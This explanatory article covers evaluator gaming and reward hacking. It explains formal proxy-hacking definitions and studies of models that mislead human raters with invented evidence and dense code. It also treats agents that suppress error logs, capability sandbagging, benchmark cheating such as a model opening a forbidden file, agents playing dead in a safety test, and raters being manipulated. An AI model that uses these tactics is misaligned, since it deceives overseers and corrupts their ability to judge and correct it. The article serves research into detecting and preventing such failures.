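# Evaluator gaming: how AI systems mislead or corrupt their graders, and how documents become too dense to audit

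## What it means to game an evaluator

Evaluator gaming means getting a good verdict without improving the thing being judged. The term covers AI systems that score well without doing the work, and companies that satisfy a regulator with paperwork while their product stays unsafe. The evaluator, or grader, can be a person who rates answers, a software test, another AI model, an auditor, or a government office.

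In an early and much-cited case, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training a robot hand to grasp objects. Human raters watched video clips of its attempts and chose the better ones. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, and the raters approved even though it was holding nothing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this behavior and how the researchers fixed it, by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge depth.

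### How a judgment becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, usually called an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that total reward tends to grow. The task enters this procedure only through the reward.

That makes the number hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is far from clear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would give a high value for a well-scrambled egg and a low value for everything else. But people can recognise a good attempt, and learning from human feedback relies on that. In the paper's experiments, a rater watched two clips of behaviour, each a second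 or two long, and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took one person less than an hour.

Paying someone to watch every attempt would cost too much, since the backflipping robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. So the researchers trained a second network to predict the raters' choices and let that network supply the reward. Such a network is a preference model, or reward model. It gives each clip a score *r* and turns the scores into a predicted choice:

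P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, there is a predicted 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices.

A preference model reflects only what raters could see, and only for the kinds of behaviour they have seen so far. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the model captured only part of the goal in the video game Pong. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the volleys went on and on.

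Chatbots go through much the same process, with written answers in place of clips. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer sources of reward alongside this one. An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It is cheaper than a human rater, but models trained on its grades inherit its blind spots. A verifiable reward comes from a program, such as a unit test or a checker for mathematical answers. Its weakness is that the program checks only a narrow part of the work. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented working the same mark as a sound derivation.

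### When a proxy can mislead

All of these arrangements involve a true value, which is what people want from the system, and a proxy reward, which is the measurable score that stands in for it. The proxy's failure to track the true value is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In its common wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The law is loose because it doesn't specify which measures fail or how badly.

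Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the slogan with a condition. Write J_true(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) for its proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy is unhackable if no step that raises it can lower the true value. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic.

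| Policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen instead of doing nothing is real progress, but the proxy stays at 0. Training on the proxy favours switching from those two rooms to only the attic, which raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1.

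If the proxy also rewards cleaning the bedroom, the problem disappears, even though the kitchen still earns nothing, because one neglected room cannot outweigh a room that the proxy does count. But the problem returns if the robot may choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning the attic on half of all days, and nothing otherwise, earns 0.5 by both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward, so the proxy again ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score near the top of the proxy's scale does not make a hackable proxy unhackable.

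A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but training may never find that change. The definition is arguably too strict, as the paper that proposed it acknowledges, because it also covers harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change but would earn no proxy reward for it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a less strict definition. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some baseline policy, and it counts as hacking any case where optimising the proxy leaves the true value below that baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this condition as J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref). Whether hacking has occurred therefore depends on the choice of baseline. An attic-only robot counts as hacking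 against a baseline worth 2, because it falls short of it, but not against a baseline worth 0, which it beats.

Neither definition predicts which qualities will suffer. An older model from economics does. It describes employees with several duties, only some of which the boss can measure, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies it to AI. An agent divides limited effort among many qualities. Each quality has a true weight *w*, and the evaluator rewards the measured ones with a weight *r*. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the real goal. The agent then gives a measured quality the weight λr + (1−λ)w, and an unmeasured one only (1−λ)w. At λ = 0.5, everything the evaluator cannot see loses half its weight. Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate,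 is a special case. If raters cannot tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, the reward puts too much weight on pleasing them, and the agent shifts its effort accordingly. The proof is sound, but much of its conclusion is already contained in the assumption that λ is above zero, and the size of λ for a given model still has to be measured.

### Four routes to a better verdict

Evaluator gaming means getting a better verdict from an evaluator by means that do not improve what the verdict is supposed to measure. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses the term in nearly this sense for language models that exploit preference models and AI judges. A system can game an evaluator in four ways, which call for different defences.

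A system misleads the evaluator's judgment when it changes what the evaluator sees or notices without tampering with the evaluator or the scoring machinery. The robot hand did this, and the natural remedy is to give the evaluator a better view.

An AI system can change its evaluator by influencing the person or model that judges, or by altering the standard they apply. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hypothesis that social media recommendation algorithms may shift users' emotional state so that they give more "likes". If this is right, the likes are sincere, and a better view of the content would not help users detect the influence. Detecting it requires a standard that does not depend on their judgment.

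An AI system that tampers with its score bypasses the evaluator's judgment and alters the process that produces the score. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The defence is ordinary security, which prevents the agent from accessing the scoring code and the data it uses.

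Making a submission too hard to check differs from the other methods because the evaluator could find the flaw, but only with more time, skill or money than they have. The resources needed for checking are the audit burden, which can grow without anyone planning it. Wang and Huang count the things that can go wrong when an agent uses several tools, since each tool can fail by itself and so can each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 40 tools give 820. An evaluator who can make five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 200 of the 820. This result depends on the share of tool pairs that interact staying fixed as tools are added, which Wang and Huang assume and which is plausible for some systems. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming within an evaluation to degrading the evaluation system itself,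 but offer only partial analysis to support this.

The routes are hard to separate cleanly. Everitt and colleagues treat holding a picture in front of the camera as tampering with the input to the reward, and holding a hand in front of the camera is similar. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as one kind of reward hacking and find the line between it and other kinds imprecise. Whether the weak point is the evaluator's view, the judge, the scoring code or the budget for checking still matters when choosing a defence.

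A regulator can be gamed in all four ways. It seldom observes safety directly, so it relies on tests, reports and documents, much as the raters relied on video. An AI system can mislead it by deliberately doing badly on a test, which *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) calls capability sandbagging. The paper notes that governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act, increasingly use capability thresholds to trigger extra scrutiny. A model that hides its ability could stay under the threshold, so in this case a low score is favourable. A firm can change the evaluator by lobbying for a weaker standard or choosing a lenient auditor. It can tamper with the score by editing the incident log that the regulator uses to calculate a compliance rating. It can also file more material than the agency's staff can read before the deadline, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information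 capture.

Institutions gamed their evaluators long before AI systems did. Skalse and colleagues cite universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. One difference is that AI training produces tricks by chance over a great many attempts, while a firm makes few submissions and has people who can plan each one.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model makes an arithmetic slip in a long answer and the rater misses it. The rater has passed bad work, but a single slip is not gaming, because it did not arise from anything that wins approval. This kind of error can become gaming if raters regularly overlook it and answers that contain it read more smoothly, because training will then make such answers more common and raise the score. The definition from Akter and colleagues requires a *systematic* rise in the proxy without a matching rise in quality,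 so one output is rarely enough to identify gaming.

A correct and well-formatted answer is harder to classify. In an example from Akter and colleagues, an AI judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to an output full of headers and bullet points over repetitive content, and 8.1 to a clear and concise summary. Humans gave them 5.1 and 7.9. To tell such cases apart without asking humans each time, the researchers changed the layout, kept the content and had the judge score the outputs again. The first output's score fell nearly four times as much as the second's (0.31 against 0.08). The method is useful, but roughly a quarter of the outputs it flags are false alarms.

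Adding headers to a correct answer is not gaming if they help the reader and the evaluator is meant to grade helpfulness. If the evaluator is meant to grade only correctness, any points the headers add are unearned, even if the answer is correct. The definition applies to the gain in score, so a single answer's score can be partly earned and partly gamed.

A student who studies past papers usually learns the subject along the way, so mark and knowledge rise together. If the examiner recycles questions and the student memorises the answers, only the mark rises. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that give AI agents opportunities to cheat, uses a different criterion, which is whether the agent violates an expectation of honest work. An agent that looks up a published proof is being helpful if the user just wants a proof, but it is cheating if the user is testing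 what it can prove unaided. The two criteria mostly agree, since a borrowed proof also ruins the user's measurement. They disagree about the recycled exam, which the student games without cheating, because the student breaks no rule but the mark is still misleading.

Measurements of how often AI systems cheat vary widely. Of the nine agents that Phan and colleagues compared on CheatBench, Grok 4.7 had the highest overall cheating score, 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, 11.2%. In one episode, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had seven protein designs rejected, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, and opened the file in its next step. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government evaluator, found successes that came from cheating in between 0.1% and 4.8% of the logs they searched, depending on the test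 and the type of cheating. They present these figures as lower bounds. The two studies covered different models and counted cheating differently. CheatBench plants a temptation in most of its tasks and includes failed attempts, whereas CAISI searched old transcripts for cheating that had worked.

The last case is a system that games its evaluator without intending to. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which AI agents learned to play dead during a safety test designed to eliminate fast-replicating variants. This is gaming by the definition, whether or not the agents had anything like a plan, because they passed the test without becoming slow replicators. Hamin and Edelman likewise define evaluation cheating by the damage to the measurement, without reference to motive. Wang and Huang borrow the economists' "as if" for the same purpose, so an agent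 need not literally maximise anything as long as it behaves as if it did.

### Whether deception needs a belief or an aim

"Deception" is a stronger word than "gaming", and philosophers disagree about whether it requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In its example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that she deceived him inadvertently, while many others hold that she only misled him because deceiving takes intent. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, takes the stricter view that a deceiver must spread false information while privately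 keeping an accurate picture of the facts. It says researchers who cannot show both should be wary of the word.

Park and colleagues instead define deception by its pattern, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They argue that the victims are equally misinformed either way, and that policymakers cannot wait for a settled theory of machine belief. They also draw on functionalism, which holds that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief in producing behaviour, and argue that some AI behaviour is hard to explain without attributing beliefs to the system. For example, CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines deception without reference to intention, as a signal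 that misleads a receiver into acting to the sender's benefit.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, supports the strict side's objection with a thought experiment. One coin flip determines whether a system trades on inside information, and another determines whether it admits this. A quarter of the time the system trades and conceals it, which looks like a cover-up even though the coin flips aren't meant to influence anyone's beliefs. Park and colleagues could answer that coin flips are not systematic. But biased coins would produce the same behavior regularly, still without any motive behind it.

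To test for a deceptive strategy, Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods, denying a trade that happened and confessing to a trade that did not. Only the denial protects the gains, so a model that leans towards the false denial but not the false confession is responding to the advantage. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, some deceptive-looking behaviour lacked the proposed mechanism. In other set-ups, though, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a misleading answer, so experiments can meet this strict standard. Meeting it still would not show that the strategy began with the model, which could have picked it up from training text or from the prompt.

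The behavioural definition is enough for deciding whether to trust a verdict. The robot hand's scores were wrong regardless of what its policy represented. The strict question matters more for what happens after the evaluator is repaired. A policy that has only settled into one trick loses its reward once the raters can judge depth, but a system that represents what its evaluator can and cannot see may look for another blind spot.

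## Misleading a human rater who cannot check everything

Human raters approve some wrong answers because they lack the time or knowledge to check them, or cannot see everything the system did. Training on their approval rewards those answers just as it rewards good ones.

### How missed errors earn reward

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the rater approves 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The rater then approves 65% of all answers (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4), and 69% of the approved answers are correct (0.45 / 0.65). Now suppose training only makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the rater approves 65% of them. The rater now approves 77.5% of all answers, but only 58% of the approved answers are correct.

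A developer who tracks only approval sees a 12.5-point improvement. Honest progress could have produced the same improvement, as the last row of this table shows.

| | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 65% | 77.5% | 58% |
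| More answers become correct | 75% | 40% | 77.5% | 87% |

The reward is equal in the last two rows, so what the model learns depends on which change is easier to make. When the model cannot answer a question, it can gain approval only by sounding right. The incentive to be right also shrinks as the rater's judgment gets worse. At the start, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises its chance of approval by 50 percentage points. Once the rater approves 65% of wrong answers, the same replacement raises it by only 25 points.

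### Testing this on real raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in the previous section, would lead models to mislead real people without anyone intending it. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive.

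The study used two tasks with known right answers. In the question-answering task, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and raters had three minutes to consult the passage, weigh the argument and decide. In the programming task, based on the APPS benchmark, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Raters had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program.

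The 35 question-answering raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 programming raters were students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues dropped the weakest candidates after a trial round and paid raters more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues trained the models with three different rewards. Two were for question answering and came from preference models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions and a more general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to build a preference model, so they imitated the raters' habits instead. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward went to programs that passed the two easiest of the about 34 tests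 that APPS supplies for each problem. This reward agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. Raters also became worse at telling right from wrong.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
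| Question answering, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters marked as correct, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, raters gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, because raters used their full three minutes on the question-answering task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific set-up, 76% in the general set-up and 90% in the programming set-up, so a few gullible raters do not account for the averages.

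### What the models learned to do

The question-answering model invented evidence before and after training, but its early inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, they looked authoritative. In one case it made up statistics about the benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The model also picked out real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its faulty reasoning. After training, it defended one answer throughout, and the faults in its reasoning were harder to spot.

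The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that still passed all three to five tests a rater typically tried. Its code had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading it and relied on their tests. The model also made fewer of the obvious errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On one problem, raters easily found the bug in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full test set, but approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

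Some of these changes, such as consistent arguments and code without obvious slips, would be improvements in another setting. But before training, raters recognised wrong answers by their inconsistency and obvious slips, and training removed these signs without removing the errors. Raters of chatbot answers rely on similar signs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a wrong answer can have. They also reported being overwhelmed by the work, which may have pushed them towards such shortcuts.

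Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something about its output. This kind of probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the programming model trained for approval, the probe did little better than chance, even after modifications meant to improve its performance.

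One explanation is that the sleeper agents had learned two modes of behaviour, which a probe could tell apart, while the approval-trained model had only learned to write programs in a certain style and had no internal signal that some were wrong. Another is that the model had such a signal and this probe missed it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a detector's success on models deliberately made deceptive is weak evidence that it will work on models that nobody meant to make deceptive.

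### Is the flawed reward to blame?

Wen and colleagues also trained a question-answering model that was rewarded only for picking the correct answer, and a programming model that was rewarded only for passing every test. With these rewards, correctness improved. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. The confidence of raters who judged programs also came to match their accuracy more closely.

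These results suggest that models learn to mislead raters because the reward differs from the truth, and that reinforcement learning does not teach them to do so when the reward is accurate. The programming result supports this fairly directly, because little changed except the reward, which went from using two easy tests to using all the tests. The question-answering result is harder to interpret. Rewarding only the choice of answer makes the reward accurate, but it also stops rewarding the argument. Raters found the resulting arguments unconvincing and often marked themselves unsure. The model may have misled them less because it was no longer rewarded for persuading them of any answer, right or wrong.

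A more serious doubt concerns how flawed the original reward was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code, intending to build on it, and published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper. They found that the preference models in the question-answering task were never given the passage, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The model in training was given only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. The critics estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question.

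The models in the original question-answering experiment therefore had almost no honest way to earn more reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, their models ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, and training mainly changed the arguments they gave for it.

The critics then repeated the general-reward version with the full passage available to both models. They also replaced the original language model, Llama 2, with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, however. So the missing text accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but the original result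 also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters cannot check everything either. That is a fair description of raters, but the raters in their study had the passage and three minutes with it, much more than the preference model had. A reward that cannot detect correctness at all is an extreme case, so the size of its effect is weak evidence about systems whose reward detects correctness fairly well.

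Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so their critique does not show how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very convincing when it is wrong. They also did not retrain the programming model, but they found that roughly a third of its problem descriptions were cut short and that a cap on program length could have encouraged dense code. Those faults are milder, and the programming result is now the stronger half of the original paper, although it rests on 10 raters and one small model from 2024. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how often standard training produces the behaviour.

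### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with three minutes could in principle have found the answer in the passage. Raters of AI agents are often worse off, because much of an agent's work happens on web pages and in software that the raters never see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what training an AI on raters' approval does in that situation.

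In their model, the agent knows everything that happens but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. From the log, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the agent by the value they expect. Write J(π) for the true value that a policy π earns on average, and J_obs(π) for the value that the rater believes it earns. Training on the rater's choices maximises J_obs. The rater can overestimate some episodes and underestimate others, so let E⁺(π) be the average overestimate and E⁻(π) the average underestimate. Then

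J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy such as the best one available.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy increases the overestimate E⁺ and looks better to the rater (J_obs rises).
- Overjustification: the policy decreases the underestimate E⁻ but does less good (J falls). It spends real value on proving itself.

A PhD student overjustifies, for example, by using all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser to go over last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to plan what comes next.

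Lang and colleagues prove that if training on approval picks a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to the rater, then the chosen policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The chosen policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so by the equation above, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher (deceptive inflation), its E⁻ lower (overjustification), or both.

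The main example is an agent that installs software. It has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with its error messages suppressed. A success then looks the same as before, but a failure does not appear in the log, so the rater cannot tell it from a decision to stop after the drivers. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts a further r points.

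Suppose r = 1, the installation has a 50% chance of working, and the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a decision to stop. The agent ends up with 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 points in total after a hidden failure and 1 point after stopping. The rater therefore expects an average of −2 points when the log is silent.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
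|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to try the installation and leave any errors visible. Training on approval instead teaches the AI to hide errors, because the rater gives a silent log −2 and an honest error message −4. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the outcome by 1.5 points on average. Hiding an error gets a higher rating than showing it whenever the rater, on seeing a silent log, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. Here that threshold is 83%. If r were 0, hiding would get a higher rating unless the rater was certain that a failure had been hidden.

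More suspicious raters would stop the agent from hiding errors, but they can also cause a problem called overjustification. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working, so the agent ought to stop, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the rater scores it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the rater scores it correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message proves to the rater that the agent isn't hiding a failure.

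The theory makes the strong assumption that raters have fixed beliefs and do not learn from experience that silent logs are a bad sign. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. Real raters do learn, but training keeps changing the behaviour they are learning about. The examples are also tiny, with an agent that chooses among four commands. They show that this kind of error can arise simply from training an agent to win the approval of raters who have a partial view, without any intent to deceive, but they don't show how common it is.

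Designers who know what the rater believes on seeing each log could correct for what the rater cannot see by using those beliefs to infer the rater's values from their choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where ordinary training had failed, and it found the best policy in three of them, once by what they consider luck. It failed in the case in the table above. A successful installation there produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so designers cannot tell from the rater's choices how much the rater values one kind of success over the other. A reward that greatly favours installations with suppressed errors fits the feedback just as well as the true reward. More feedback from the same log would not show which reward is right, but feedback from a log that the agent cannot silence would.

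### Time and training for raters

More time would help in some tasks. In QuALITY, three to five people without a time limit decide which answer is correct, so careful reading evidently works there, though it is impractical for the many thousands of judgments that training requires. But in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting lies and unsafe plans, and found that much longer working times did not reliably go with higher accuracy.

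A less time-consuming option is to check only a random sample. If experts check a few hundred outputs without a time limit, the developer can estimate the false positive rate and track it alongside approval during training. In the first table of this section, the false positive rate distinguishes the model that became more convincing from the one that became more correct, which approval alone cannot do. Wen and colleagues found their effect similarly, by comparing raters' verdicts with known answers.

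Practice and majority voting both make ratings more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual accuracy was 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later round with raters from the same pool, who had more experience by then. Combining several raters' verdicts by majority vote raised first-round accuracy to 80.6%. Voting corrects errors that raters make independently, but evaluator gaming produces errors that most raters share. If an invented statistic convinces 70% of raters, a majority vote will usually approve it.

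### AI help for raters

A language model can also help raters by criticising the output, finding evidence or suggesting a verdict, but raters may simply adopt its opinion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

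Jain and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of help, each given to a separate group of raters. They focused on 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was unsure and people did better than it did. Accuracy rose significantly only when raters saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. These raters scored 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. They did better than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when it was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall.

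Once the raters had more practice, showing them the evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters without help.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks. One group of raters chose among three candidate answers, each with a short rationale from an AI model. Another worked through subtasks that a second AI model had mostly filled in. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the first kind of help and 64.5% with the second. But on questions that the AI model helping them got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. In a test of recognising unsafe plans made by AI agents, accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind and 84.9% with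 the second. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate cause and effect, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

For training, a rater's accuracy on the model's errors matters more than their average accuracy. If the helper and the model being judged share blind spots, as two versions of the same system probably would, help can raise the rater's average accuracy while causing them to miss more of the errors that training will reinforce. Such help would look like a success in most evaluations.

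Written critiques also have a mixed record. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier work, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out bugs in code, outperformed individual people. However, a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers, helped judges only when the debaters knew something the judge did not. Critiques can also fail when a flaw is much harder to find than to hide, a problem covered in a later section.

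Another option is to divide the work between the AI and people. Jain and colleagues let the AI judge the sentences on which its confidence was high and sent the rest to people who saw only the AI's evidence. The combination scored 91.3%, against 87.7% for the AI alone. This depended on the AI's confidence being lower when it was likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of combining human and AI answers, and on average even the best rule for dividing the questions did 0.3 points worse than relying on the more accurate of the two. A perfect rule would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for the AI alone, but they found no dependable way to tell whose answer to trust.

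None of these studies trained a model on the verdicts of raters who had AI help. Doing so would favour errors that both the rater and the helper miss, just as ordinary training favours errors that raters miss. How quickly a model would learn to make these errors is unknown, and that speed matters most in deciding whether AI help would keep working during training.

### Judging the outcome later

Raters can also wait to judge an output until they see what it leads to, since someone who approves a confident answer on the spot may think differently after acting on it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a faster version, in which raters give feedback after seeing simulated consequences.

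Lang and colleagues' example shows why hindsight could work. A hidden failure and a decision to stop produce the same log but leave the computer in different states. A user who runs into the broken installation a week later can tell the two apart, and will value the policy of hiding errors at its true 3 points instead of 4.5. Trying openly, at 3.5, is then the better choice again.

If raters wait to see an output's consequences before judging it, feedback arrives slowly, and by then it may be hard to tell which of many actions caused the result. Some harms may not appear for years, such as those from a security hole that nobody has yet exploited. Simulating the consequences avoids the delay, but the rater then depends on the simulator, and a model could learn to produce outputs whose simulated consequences look better than the real ones. Judging in hindsight also requires the rater's standards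 to stay the same in the meantime, which is doubtful if the system's answers influence what the rater believes or wants.

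## Changing the rater instead of the work

A system corrupts a rater when it changes the person's beliefs, mood, preferences or incentives so that the same work gets a better rating. Misleading a rater about the work is different because it doesn't change the rater's standards.

Suppose a user who wants to lose weight rates the meal plans that a chatbot makes. The chatbot could mislead the user by saying that a 900-calorie dinner has 500 calories, or it could change the user by persuading them over several weeks that calories don't matter. Telling the user the true figure would lower the rating in the first case but not in the second. Correct information also doesn't remove the effects of mood and incentives. A compliment can lift the rating of a mediocre plan, and an auditor whose income depends on the audited firm has a reason to be lenient even when they have all the facts.

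A developer can look for such changes by asking users to rate a fixed set of old answers before and after they spend time with the system. Because the answers are the same both times, a rise in scores means the users have changed. A second group that rates the same answers twice without using the system would show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

### When influencing the rater pays

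Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out whether an agent could gain by influencing something. The diagrams show the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds, and other relevant variables as circles, with an arrow wherever one can affect another. An agent has an instrumental goal to change something if it can do so and the change would raise its reward. Anything it has such a goal to change must therefore lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

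*Agent Incentives* (2021) applies this test to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The opinions lie on a path from the system's decision to its reward, so the system may gain by changing them. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings has a similar diagram, in which an early reply affects the user's mood or beliefs, which affect the ratings of later replies.

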